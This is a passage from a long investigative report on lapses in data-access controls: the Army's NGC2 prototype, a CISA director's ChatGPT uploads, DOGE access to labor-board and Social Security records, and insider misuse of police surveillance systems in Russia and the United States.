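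It is unclear how finely the repaired system divided the data. In October 2025, after the Army had announced the fixes, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey still described attribute-based access control as something "we really want to achieve" and was asking how to tag and label the data, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. The quick repairs may therefore have restored ordinary permissions and logs while the harder work of labelling records continued.

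Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the use of a memo. He said that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that a conversation could have brought the right people together. A written finding gives later auditors something to check the repairs against and makes it harder for anyone to claim they weren't told, although a conversation may well get a setting changed sooner. Obadal's remark could discourage the next official from writing a memo. The memo does not seem to have ended Chiulli's career, since a U.S. Army page listed him as acting chief information officer in early 2026.

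### From one gun to a corps

NGC2 grew quickly after the memo. Joseph Welch, who led the programme, told reporters in autumn 2025 that the Army could now approve new tools for the network in days, a process that had normally taken up to a year. Faster approval gets security fixes onto the network sooner, but it leaves reviewers less time to find flaws in new applications.

In the final defence bill for fiscal 2026, Congress withheld half of the programme's money until the Army gave more detail on buying, testing and fielding the network, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*.

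In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead work on the common data layer, with Palantir and Raft as partners (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). Lockheed Martin, which had been testing a rival version with another division, moved into a supporting role (DefenseScoop, 2026). After a large exercise in California in July, the Army declared NGC2 ready to scale.

Reporters at that exercise heard about security measures that address some of Chiulli's complaints. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, and that each application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it joined the network. The Army had turned away suppliers that couldn't meet its requirements. During recent tests, monitoring tools detected one application behaving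 oddly and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. If the tools work as described, the Army can now see at least some of what happens on the network, which it could not in September 2025.

The Army made these claims at an event it hosted, and they concern software more than people. Officials gave no comparable detail on which soldiers can read which data. An earlier version made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. The division's commanders pressed suppliers to change it, and soldiers now log in only once. The change was sensible, since soldiers tend to find ways around a control they can't use under fire. But security now depends more on the checks after login, so the lack of detail about who can read what matters more.

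GAO's August audit found that the Army hoped to equip 11 divisions and four corps with the network by the end of fiscal 2032 but had neither a detailed schedule nor an estimate of the full cost. The audit did not test the network's security, and the Army's own evaluators had left a review of the system's vulnerabilities for future tests.

On 30 September the Army gave Anduril another contract, worth $162.8 million at first and up to $1.8 billion over five years, to extend the common data layer to I Corps, which commands soldiers across the Indo-Pacific. Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026) notes that units there will be thousands of miles apart, with unreliable connections. A tablet that loses its connection must rely on the last permissions it received, so it may still admit a user whose access the Army has since withdrawn.

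Dan Driscoll, a former Army Secretary, argued that the biggest risk to national defence is "not moving fast enough". The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 takes a similar view. There is a good case for speed when the old equipment is slow enough to get soldiers killed, and a small prototype is a low-risk place to discover missing controls. The Army found them at that stage because Chiulli looked for them. It is still doubtful whether the Army's labels and permissions have kept pace with a network that grew from one gun to thousands of devices in under a year.

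### The director's ChatGPT files

On 27 January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), defends the US government's civilian networks. Politico cited four officials who remained anonymous because they feared retribution.

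None of the files was classified, but they included CISA contracting documents marked "for official use only", a label for sensitive information that the government does not intend to release. Nobody has published the documents, so outsiders can't judge how damaging they were. Contracting documents can show which security products an agency buys and which weaknesses it is paying someone to fix.

DHS blocked ChatGPT for other employees at the time. Gottumukkala had asked the office of CISA's chief information officer for special permission to use it soon after he joined the agency in May 2025. One official told Politico that Gottumukkala "forced CISA's hand" and then abused the access. CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, said that "some employees" had received an authorised temporary exception, with DHS controls in place. She said his use was short-term and limited and had ended in mid-July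 2025. Her statement, as quoted in The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*, did not deny the uploads.

The uploads set off automated alerts designed to keep government material from leaving. DHS did better at detection than Google, whose software missed most of Ding's uploads, but the alerts do not appear to have stopped the files from reaching OpenAI. In August senior DHS officials reviewed whether the uploads had harmed government systems, and Gottumukkala went through the material with them. The department has not published the result.

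Once OpenAI had copies of the contracting files, DHS could no longer decide who at the company might read them, how long it kept them or how well it guarded them. A less certain harm is that the material could reach ChatGPT's nearly one billion users, as The Independent warned. This is unlikely for a few contracting files, because OpenAI would have to train a model on them and the model would then have to reproduce them for someone.

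On 5 February, Senator Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, requested every uploaded document, the reasons for the exception, the review's findings and an account of any attempt to have OpenAI remove the files (Grassley, 2026). He set a deadline of 19 February. Neither an answer nor any official finding that Gottumukkala broke a rule appears to be public. Nick Andersen has since become acting director.

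### Missing controls and an exempt user

The Army's prototype lacked basic controls for all users because its builders assembled it in weeks and postponed adding them. CISA's controls applied to nearly all staff, but its most senior official had permission to bypass one of them. Suppliers can fix the Army's problem by writing software or changing settings, whereas CISA had to decide who may refuse a request from the director.

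An office that reports to the director is badly placed to do that. DHS could have required someone outside CISA to approve exceptions for the agency's leaders. Gottumukkala may have had good reason to try a tool that millions of people use at work, but DHS could have narrowed his exception so that he could use ChatGPT without uploading marked documents. Software that recognises the words "for official use only" could have blocked those files. McCarthy did not explain what the "DHS controls" were, so it is unclear whether anyone had tried this.

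In the CISA case, DHS had alerts to investigate and could ask one known user about particular files. If someone had misused the Army's prototype in early September 2025, investigators would have had no log of the user's actions. The potential harm was also greater in the Army's case, since battlefield data can reveal where soldiers are. CISA's exception covered a small number of people and one application, whereas staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) obtained much wider exceptions at other agencies.

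### CISA's lost staff

CISA was shrinking fast when Gottumukkala arrived. Geller (2025), in *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*, reported in early June that about 1,000 people had left. Around 600 of them had accepted a buyout, and an internal memo showed that nearly all of its senior officials had left, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

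The losses therefore came before at least some of the uploads, and probably all of them. But the cuts do not appear to have disabled any of the controls. ChatGPT was blocked for other staff, the alerts went off, and senior officials followed them up. The cuts could plausibly have made a difference only to the decision to grant the exception. With so many senior people gone, fewer may have had the standing to refuse a new director. At least half a dozen CISA employees also had to go on leave in 2025 after Gottumukkala reportedly failed a polygraph test, though he rejects that characterisation. If this happened before the uploads, it could have made others reluctant to object.

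No public evidence favors that explanation over the simpler one that people find it hard to refuse their boss. None of the accounts identifies who approved the exception or suggests that the office was short of staff. In CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* (February 2026), people who had worked with the agency listed the loss of staff and Gottumukkala's weak leadership as separate problems.

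The cuts may have done more harm to CISA's work for others. One former senior official said that with hundreds fewer people "we are undoubtedly doing less". But five Democratic members of Congress wrote in August 2026 that "little is known" about the effect on the agency's programmes and asked GAO to investigate, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would remove about 900 jobs, but in November 2026 the White House said CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to add over 400 more.

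GAO could learn something about the ChatGPT lapse by finding out who approved the exception and whether agencies that kept their staff gave their leaders similar exceptions. The lawmakers' request reportedly covers staffing and programmes, but neither of these questions.

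## Labor board and Social Security records: controls lifted on instruction

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025 and told the heads of federal agencies to give it full and prompt access to all their unclassified records and IT systems. DOGE therefore did not need an exception like the one CISA gave its director. Two officials reported to Congress that year that people at their agencies had set aside security rules to provide such access: Daniel Berulis, an IT specialist at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), in April, and Charles Borges, the chief data officer of the Social Security Administration (SSA), in August. Neither agency accepts that it suffered a breach, and no investigator has published a finding that anyone stole data from either one.

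### The case for access

SSA pays out more than $1.5 trillion a year, and DOGE's stated aim there was to find fraud, waste and abuse. Finding payments to dead people, or one person claiming under two names, requires comparing records across the whole system, which takes wider access than processing a single claim. The administration also argued that the president has authority over how agencies do their work. The DOGE team at SSA formally worked for the agency, as employees or on loan, and federal privacy law lets an agency's staff see the records they need for their duties.

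Two unions and a retirees' group sued, and the case was largely about whether the DOGE team needed access to so much data. Judge Ellen Hollander barred the team from personal data in March 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reports that she objected to DOGE's methods rather than to the work itself. Her order still allowed access to anonymised data and, under certain conditions, to particular people's records. That would suit a lot of fraud detection, because an analyst can search coded records for odd patterns and ask for names only when a record looks suspicious.

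Federal appeals judge Robert King wrote that the DOGE team had more access than all but the most trusted SSA employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025). But on 6 June the Supreme Court let the team have the records while the case continued, "in order for those members to do their work", as quoted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Wins at Supreme Court; Conservative Majority Ends Limits on Data Access*.

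### What Berulis found at the labor board

The NLRB investigates unfair treatment of workers, and its case files contain lists of union activists, witness statements and companies' confidential business records. DOGE engineers arrived at the agency's headquarters in the first week of March 2025, according to Berulis's account in NPR's *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data*. Colleagues told him that the engineers had demanded owner-level accounts, which give users almost unlimited power to read, copy and alter data. An IT staff member suggested a quick way to set up the accounts so that the agency could still track their use. Berulis says staff were told in reply to stay out of DOGE's way.

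He has better evidence of what happened on the network. The chart he gave Congress shows only one noticeable spike, when about 10 gigabytes of data, nearly all of it text, left the agency. Just before that, another chunk of data had left the case management system. Nobody at the agency had been making backups or moving files that week. The logs that should have recorded outbound traffic were missing, and the system attributed some actions only to "a deleted account". Somebody had also switched off monitoring tools and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and created and then deleted a key to the agency's storage.

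Ten gigabytes is about 0.1% of the NLRB's archive, but it could hold more than three million pages of plain text. The 50-gigabyte limit used earlier to illustrate how a company might protect model weights would have allowed that much data out in a single day.

Berulis inferred that DOGE's engineers had taken case files and disguised where they sent them. He saw about 1,000 times the usual number of requests to look up internet addresses, and thieves can hide stolen data in such requests. A DOGE engineer's public GitHub page had also briefly listed a project called "NxGenBdoorExtract". NxGen is the case management system, and "Bdoor" could mean "backdoor", but NPR could not recover the code. Russ Handorf, a former FBI cyber specialist who reviewed the records, found them alarming but said nobody could prove who was responsible without an investigation. Berulis said he could not attest to what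 the engineers were doing with the data.

Someone at a Russian internet address tried to log in to a new DOGE account with the correct username and password within minutes of DOGE getting access, according to Berulis. The system blocked the attempts. If he is right about the password, someone outside the agency probably had a working credential.

The NLRB's spokesman, Tim Bearese, denied almost all of this. He said DOGE had neither requested nor received access to the agency's systems, and that an internal inquiry had found no breach.

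### An account that can erase its own record

The NLRB keeps its systems in Microsoft's cloud, where a customer's accounts, data and settings together make up a "tenant". A tenant owner can get through all four steps of the engineer's request described at the start, because the owner can change each one. The owner can create a new identity, give it permission to read the case files, remove any limit on copying them, turn off the log, and then delete the identity.

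If a user could have erased the logs, finding no trace of copying is only weak evidence that none took place. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators think it equally likely that someone did or did not copy the files, and they then find no trace of copying. If the logs were intact and would have caught 95% of such copying, the chance that it happened falls from 50% to about 5%. If a guilty user could have erased the record and would have done so nine times out of ten, the chance falls only to about 48%. An innocent user of such an account can't use the logs to clear himself either.

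Missing logs are suspicious in themselves, but they can also result from bad settings. Berulis said that for years the NLRB had been unable to afford tools for detecting insider threats.

The usual remedy is to copy every log entry immediately to storage that someone else runs and the owner can't delete from. An order to stop logging is then itself logged as the last entry. RAND calls for a log that nobody can edit starting at SL2. Auditors rarely need owner-level accounts. When the NLRB's inspector general needs case files, the agency provides a guest account that can open only those files.

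### What the auditors checked

GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) found no evidence that DOGE staff had used the NLRB's systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025. GAO left out the events of March because the NLRB's inspector general was already investigating them. NLRB officials told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April, the day NPR published its story. If so, the engineers Berulis described as being there in March were not from DOGE or were never there.

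GAO's auditors did learn what DOGE later asked for. Two staff on loan from another agency requested access to all seven personnel systems, and the NLRB gave one of them the power to create accounts, change colleagues' access and delete documents in a system of employment records. But neither person collected the laptop they needed to start work.

A Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) drew attention to a footnote in the audit. The NLRB had deleted the pair's accounts on individual systems before GAO could inspect them, so GAO could not check what privileges those accounts had. The article overstates this as the loss of any record of what the pair did. They could reach those systems only through their main network accounts, which the NLRB kept, and the logs showed that nobody had signed in. The deletion neither strengthens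 nor weakens the March allegations.

The inspector general's investigation was still open in July 2026, more than a year after the agency confirmed it to FedScoop (*National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach*, 2025). No findings appear to be public. Berulis says he and his colleagues had also prepared a request for help from CISA, but that someone halted it without explanation. While preparing his disclosure, he found a threatening note taped to his door with drone photographs of him walking near his home. His lawyer said they did not know who had left it (Clark, *DOGE whistleblower says he was stalked and threatened after raising alarm*, 2025).

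### A live copy of the Social Security file

Borges also learned much of what he reported from colleagues, but he had their emails and forms to support it. According to Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), SSA staff gave two DOGE team members access to sensitive databases in mid-March 2025 without the written request and supervisor's approval the agency requires. The permissions let them edit data as well as read it. Their access also used an "equipment PIN", which identifies a device instead of a person, so a log might not have shown who was using it.

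Hollander issued her first order on Thursday 20 March. SSA removed the team's access to its data warehouse the next day. That evening, Borges says, career staff received instructions to restore it for two DOGE employees, with 42 permission profiles that went beyond their previous access. On Monday, the information security office revoked the profiles that lacked proper requests.

His most serious concern was a copy of Numident, the database of everything people put on their applications for a Social Security number, including their birthplace, citizenship and parents' names. Requests for the copy began four days after the Supreme Court ruling.

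| Date in 2025 | Decision, according to the documents Borges cited |
|---|---|
| 10–11 June | John Solly, an employee linked to DOGE, asks for cloud space for Numident data, and the request grows to include full administrative control |
| 12 June | A career official sends a form that rates the plan as very high risk |
| 23 June | Technology officials approve the administrative control but hold back the data until they know how to monitor it |
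| 25 June | Michael Russo, a former chief information officer linked to DOGE, approves copying the live data |
| 15 July | Aram Moghaddassi, the chief information officer and a DOGE team member, authorises the system and accepts all the risks |

The risk form warned that unauthorised access to Numident would be catastrophic, and that administrators of the new space could open it to the public internet. It recommended using no live data, keeping the agency's usual infrastructure team in charge and getting a full security authorisation. To Borges's knowledge, nobody had followed any of these recommendations. Moghaddassi wrote that "the business need is higher than the security risk".

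The stated purpose was to improve how SSA exchanges data, and Borges did not consider such a project dangerous in itself. He inferred that the copy was at risk because the agency had no independent way to see who was using it, but he did not report that anyone had stolen it. As chief data officer he should have been able to check, but several people never answered his questions, and he learned that the agency's lawyers had advised staff not to answer.

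Democratic minority staff on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reported that SSA's own assessment put the chance of a catastrophic breach at 35–65%. An official probably picked this range on a form rather than calculating it. The form's overall score of 15 would fit a common scheme that multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from one to five, with likelihood rated three and impact five. It is unclear what period the estimate covers.

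SSA responded in August 2025 that the data was in a long-established environment cut off from the internet, that senior career officials had administrative access with oversight from its security team, and that it knew of no compromise. But a member of the technology staff told Borges in an internal reply that month that Moghaddassi's two cloud accounts were self-administered and that the infrastructure team did not manage them. Both statements could be true if career officials also had access, though they would then have been overseeing the head of their own department.

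### The government corrects its statements

In January 2026 the Justice Department notified Hollander that SSA had found problems with what it had told her the previous March. Alethea Swift (2026) forwarded the notice to the appeals court in *AFSCME v. SSA*, a filing for the plaintiffs. The notice contains the firmest evidence in either case, because the government was admitting facts that hurt its own position.

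From 7 to 17 March 2025, DOGE team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company whose servers SSA had not approved for this. SSA does not know what they shared or whether it is still on Cloudflare's servers. The agency stands by its statement to the court that it had continuous network monitoring, but it did not discover the sharing until a review that began months later.

A team member had also searched Numident for personal data on the morning of 24 March, four days after Hollander's order. SSA ended the team's access around noon and certified its compliance later that day. The search is consistent with Borges's claim that someone had restored access on the Friday evening, though the notice does not explain why the member still had access.

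Another team member had signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. SSA has seen no evidence that the group received its data. SSA referred the matter to the Office of Special Counsel under the Hatch Act, which restricts federal employees' political activity. Even if the group never received the data, the agreement shows the risk that access granted for one purpose will be used for another.

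The notice never mentions the cloud copy, so it did not confirm Borges's allegations about it. The watchdog group American Oversight nevertheless wrote in *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* that the notice "seemingly confirmed" them.

On 10 April 2026 the appeals court vacated Hollander's injunction because the plaintiffs had not shown that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). The same judges called the government's admissions "alarming" (Law & Crime, 2026). Hollander (2026) then allowed the plaintiffs to start collecting evidence. The Social Security Administration argued in its *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026) that the case was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team. Hager's *The Untold Saga of What Happened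 When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (2025) weakens that argument, since it reported that key members had moved into permanent jobs at the agency, some of them running its technology. Hollander's *Order* (2026) of 26 June rejected the motion.

An anonymous whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer, who had left SSA for a government contractor, told colleagues he had two databases, at least one of them on a thumb drive, and wanted to use the data at his new company. He reportedly expected a presidential pardon if this proved illegal. Newsmax's *Whistleblower* (2026), which relays the Washington Post's reporting, notes that the complaint does not allege that he uploaded anything. The engineer, the company and SSA deny the story. SSA's inspector general told Congress in March that the office was reviewing the complaint, according to NPR's *The government is investigating new claims that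 DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026).

| Claim | Status in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE staff shared SSA data through an unapproved server | Confirmed | SSA's admission |
| A team member searched Numident after the court order | Confirmed | SSA's admission |
| Officials linked to DOGE approved a live copy of Numident in the cloud | Confirmed | Internal emails and forms |
| Nobody independent was monitoring that copy | Disputed | Borges's documents against SSA's statement |
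| DOGE engineers used NLRB systems in March 2025 | Disputed | Berulis's records against the agency's denial |
| A former DOGE engineer kept SSA databases | Disputed | One anonymous complaint, denied by everyone it concerns |
| Who sent 10 gigabytes out of the NLRB, and what it contained | Unresolved | Inspector general's investigation |
| What DOGE staff put on Cloudflare, and who saw it | Unresolved | SSA has been unable to find out |
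| Whether DOGE's access to SSA records was lawful | Unresolved | No final ruling |

Some of this may take years to settle. GAO was still auditing DOGE's access at SSA in March 2026. American Oversight sued SSA in November for emails about the cloud copy and the thumb drive, after the agency produced no documents, according to FedScoop's *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests*. The Supreme Court has also agreed to hear a dispute over whether a different group may gather evidence about DOGE's work. CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access DOGE* reports that the Court will probably decide by summer 2027.

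### When the person in charge lifts the control

A career official at SSA used the risk form as intended, identifying the danger, suggesting safer ways to do the project and sending the form to the officer whose signature the policy required. But that officer belonged to the group that wanted the access. Two-person authorization offers little protection if the requester and the approver are on the same team.

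SSA is a better example of institutional decay than CISA. Its acting commissioner, Michelle King, resigned in February 2025 after refusing to hand over the data DOGE wanted. People linked to DOGE then held the post that approves risk. This loss of independence came before the Numident was copied and affected the control that should have prevented the copying. The Senate minority staff describe the same pattern at three agencies, where officials who questioned DOGE lost their positions and its associates became chief information officers. The staff are Democrats investigating a Republican administration, and they rely partly on anonymous sources, but the SSA documents support them on this point. No theft has been confirmed, so the decay explains only why protection weakened.

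There is also no public evidence of corruption. Elon Musk, who led DOGE at first, had companies with cases before the NLRB. That conflict of interest is a good reason to keep his staff away from the case files, but it does not show that anyone received a benefit for providing access.

The administration has a fair point that if career staff could veto any order they thought unsafe, voters would have little control over how the government works. But leaders can have the power to override controls without being able to do so secretly. An agency could require a written order that names each user and expires after a set time, keep the logs where those users can't reach them, and notify the inspector general automatically. This would have delayed DOGE by perhaps an hour. An IT staffer at the NLRB reportedly offered a similar arrangement, and if Berulis's account is right, refusing that offer is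 much harder to defend than requesting access.

### The xAI key

In July 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that Marko Elez, a DOGE employee, had published a script on GitHub containing a private API key for xAI, Musk's AI company. Anyone who copied the key could have used at least 52 xAI models, including a days-old version of Grok 4. The script disappeared soon after the security firm GitGuardian warned Elez, but the key still worked when Krebs published his story.

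The key did not expose any weights, and xAI could cancel it. This looks like a common kind of carelessness. Programmers publish keys so often that GitGuardian scans public code for them. A key that expired after a few hours would have done much less harm.

Elez also had access to government databases, including some at SSA and the Treasury. GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) found that one DOGE employee had access to three federal payment systems in early 2025. The employee sent payment information to another agency's DOGE team without encrypting it or getting approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Worker Got Treasury Payment Data Without Security Checks*. Treasury had also mistakenly given the employee permission to change and delete data in one system, though GAO found no sign that anyone altered anything. Court filings from 2025 attribute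 what appear to be the same lapses to Elez.

It is not publicly known whether he used the xAI key for government work, and the leak is not evidence that government records reached the company. There is no public evidence that anyone used the NLRB or SSA records with AI tools, though people outside the two agencies have raised the possibility. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier and others warned that xAI could benefit from training on data DOGE had collected, and Borges's lawyers cited reporting that DOGE "could be" seeking Social Security data for that purpose. Two of NPR's sources said federal managers had warned employees that AI might review their emails, especially the weekly lists of accomplishments that Musk had demanded, but that warning did not concern case files or Numident. Without reliable logs of who copied those records, neither agency can easily rule out that anyone used them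 with AI tools.

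## Police surveillance systems: access sold in Moscow and misused in the United States

Moscow's police camera system kept the kind of log that was missing at the labor board, but strangers could still buy access to the system. In the summer of 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, a 20-year-old volunteer for the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, answered an advert offering to trace people through the city's facial-recognition cameras. She paid 16,000 roubles (about $200) and sent a photograph of herself. Bacchi reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation that nobody asked why she wanted the search. Two days later she received 79 snapshots from the previous month with times and addresses, enough to work out her home, workplace and habits.

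Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the information about her whereabouts was correct in 71% of cases. That could be accurate enough for a stalker, who mainly needs the addresses that recur, but the errors might also lead him to pursue someone else.

Moscow's precautions included personal accounts for officers, a signed promise not to share passwords, and a log entry whenever an officer viewed or saved footage, according to OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022). But Human Rights Watch notes that officers also received facial-recognition data through links that were easy to pass on. A log of account use may not show who opened a forwarded link.

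The authorities investigated two police officers after Kuznetsova's case became public. Both pleaded guilty. The court fined them 10,000 and 20,000 roubles and closed the case, which under Russian law leaves them without a conviction. The fines were about the price of one search, 16,000 roubles. How the sellers divided the money is not public, but if an officer kept half of each payment, three sales would cover the larger fine.

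Moscow's IT department said illegal access was rare. Roskomsvoboda had documented at least seven residents whose data was on sale that year. The system had become fully operational only in 2020, so corruption appears to have defeated new controls rather than ones that had weakened with age.

### The Russian market in state records

In the Russian trade known as *probiv*, people who can open a database at work look someone up and sell the result, usually through a middleman. The sellers of call records are often phone-shop employees, according to Meduza's *Too much is slipping through* (2025), a translation of an investigation by the Russian outlet Verstka. Police officers sell internal bulletins. In July 2025, police arrested seven people over the sale of database access. Mediazona (2025) found that four of their names matched those of people who had worked at the Interior Ministry centre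 that runs the ministry's databases.

Some insiders run searches as a favour. A court convicted Olga Lavrinenko, a senior police investigator in the Omsk region, of looking up seven people for a retired colleague who had become a private detective. The court found that she had received no money.

Verstka's sources gave these prices in roubles:

| Record | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone subscriber's basic details | 1,300–4,000 | From 8,500 |
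| One month of call and message logs | Up to 30,000 | Up to 150,000 |
| Passport information | About 1,400 | 9,500–23,000 |
| Border crossings, from the security service FSB | 2,500 | Up to 33,000 |
| Property ownership | 2,000 | 2,500 |

The price of a property record rose by only a quarter, so general inflation explains little of the other increases. Sellers attribute those increases to risk, because fewer insiders will now sell sensitive records cheaply.

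### How the market exposed the state's own agents

Intelligence officers' passport, phone and flight records go into the same databases as everyone else's, so a clerk selling a passenger list may not know that an officer is on it. In December 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners used phone and travel records to name FSB officers who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. In The Moscow Times (2021), Mark Galeotti attributed such exposures largely to the black market in data.

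Investigators can learn a lot by comparing ordinary records. Suppose one traveller in 10,000 flies to the same city as Navalny within a day of him. If Navalny's trips are unrelated, only one in a trillion would do so three times by chance, so a name on all three passenger lists is well worth checking.

The state cannot reliably protect its agents by deleting their records or giving them false names. A false name builds up its own record of flights and calls, and a missing record can look suspicious if the person clearly travelled. The state would have to stop the sale of everyone's records. Foreign intelligence services can also buy them for a few hundred dollars, and they have no reason to publish what they find.

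Russia's leaders seem to have reached a similar conclusion. A source close to the presidential administration told Verstka that the leaks were no longer useful to those in power and that "too much is slipping through". A new criminal provision punishes the illegal use, transfer, collection or storage of personal computer data with up to ten years in prison. Police have also raided news outlets and arrested journalists, so the campaign shields officials from scrutiny in addition to protecting citizens' privacy.

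Prosecutions in Russia have reached people inside the security services. According to Mediazona's *Breached* (2025), a Moscow court ordered two men held in pre-trial detention on suspicion of creating Solaris, a look-up service. One allegedly has ties to the FSB, and the other is a former defence ministry official. In another case, Caucasian Knot reports that a court convicted a police major of abuse of office and taking a bribe. It sentenced him to five years in a penal colony and fined him 670,000 roubles, ten times the bribe. But Andrei Karpov, a former officer who admitted selling police briefings to his journalist nephew, received a four-year suspended sentence, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

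Verstka found that more than 94% of defendants in *probiv*-related cases avoid custody, although the figures also include phone and computer scammers. The higher prices suggest that the crackdown has reduced the supply of insiders without ending the trade. The Moscow Times (2025) reported in November that a black-market provider had used leaked airline records to compile a database of people who had left Russia for more than two months since the invasion of Ukraine, and was offering it to customers.

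China has a similar market. In 2016 reporters at *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a Guangzhou newspaper, paid 700 yuan (about $100) for a colleague's records, including flights and hotel stays. In 2024 researchers at the security firm SpyCloud described Chinese-language Telegram channels that sold look-ups and advertised for insiders at government agencies. The reporters' purchase shows that somebody could supply real records, but the adverts don't prove that any official answered them. The best-known leak of Chinese police data may not have required a corrupt insider. In 2022 an anonymous seller asked for ten bitcoin for a Shanghai police database said to cover a billion people, and security researchers concluded that the database had been reachable online without a password.

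### American officers and licence plates

In most documented cases of police camera misuse in the United States, officers tracked people they knew. Flock Safety, the largest supplier of licence-plate readers, has more than 120,000 cameras that photograph passing cars and use AI to read their plates. An officer can enter a plate number without a warrant and see where the cameras have recorded the car. Many departments share their data, so a search can extend far beyond the officer's own town.

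The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of or charged with misusing license plate readers. In 26 cases, investigators said the targets were the officers' current or former partners, those people's new partners, or women the officers wanted to meet.

| Officer | Searches | How they came to light | Status |
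|---|---|---|---|
| Zachary Klein, Texas | Over 25,000 | A reporter analysed the log | Pleaded guilty; five years in prison |
| Josue Ayala, Wisconsin | 179 | The people he tracked looked up their own plates | Pleaded guilty; prosecutors agreed to recommend a fine |
| Cristian Morales, Wisconsin | 5 | His ex-girlfriend complained to another police department | Pleaded no contest; six months in jail, three years' probation |
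| Asad Zahir, Kentucky | 2,048 | Flock's automated audit tool | Charged |
| Christopher Goodson, Florida | 717 | A newspaper contacted his wife | Charged |

Klein, an officer in the small city of Lufkin, tracked an ex-girlfriend, her relatives and men she had dated. USA TODAY's *Prolific Flock misuser sent to prison* reports that he searched one license plate an average of 20 times a day for three months. He pleaded guilty to 100 felony counts. He was also the lead investigator in a manslaughter case that may collapse because his conduct damaged his credibility as a witness.

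The penalties were not proportional to the number of searches, and even one search can do a lot of harm, depending on what it reveals. Ayala searched his partner's plate 124 times and the plate of his partner's ex 55 times, according to Straight Arrow News' *Police officer's arrest highlights private surveillance concerns over Flock cameras*. He avoided a felony charge by agreeing to resign, as TMJ4's *Former Milwaukee officer pleads guilty to misdemeanor for stalking ex-girlfriend* explains. Morales went to jail, as Boston 25 News' *Affidavit* reports, though The Marshall Project (2026) gives only five searches for him. But an affidavit alleged that he had used Flock to check whether his then-girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic, and had then tried to get her medical records.

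### How common is it?

Atlanta's police department audited 115,578 Flock searches from 2026 and flagged about 79, or 0.07%, for further review (Abusaid, 2026, *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*). The city stressed that a flagged search may be legitimate. Police in McDonough, Georgia, cleared all 32 searches their audit flagged, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No misuse of Flock cameras in McDonough, audit reveals*. Atlanta's police chief said in September that he expected answers within 60 days, but in mid-November 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026) reported that the investigation could take up to 60 more days.

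A rate per search is a poor measure of how many officers misuse the system, because 79 searches could come from one officer or from 79. Even if all 50 of the Post's cases involved Flock, they would amount to about one for every 2,800 of its 140,000 active users. David Ulevitch, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in Flock, called the number of cases "infinitesimally small".

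Departments had not been looking for misuse before Flock introduced its audit tool in April 2026. By the end of July, Georgia alone had arrested at least 20 officials, according to Reason's *Georgia Has Arrested At Least 20 Officials* (2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (2026) reports that Savannah's police department fired six employees in one month after the software flagged possible misuse. In Indianapolis, one officer reported himself, and the audit that followed led to charges against five officers, according to WFYI's *Five Indianapolis police officers charged for misusing Flock cameras* (2026).

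### Sale and private misuse leave different traces

Selling look-ups can be harder to detect than stalking. An officer who stalks someone searches the same few license plates repeatedly, often at odd hours, and may reveal himself by telling the victim where she has been. An officer who sells look-ups might search 50 strangers once each, which looks like ordinary detective work. The buyer has reason to keep quiet, and the person traced has probably never met the officer. Kuznetsova exposed a sale only because she had bought a look-up of herself.

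Software can find a stalker by counting how often each officer searches each plate, but investigators need evidence of payment, or test purchases like Kuznetsova's, to find a seller. Higher penalties may raise the price sellers charge, as they seem to have done in Russia, but probably matter less to someone acting out of jealousy.

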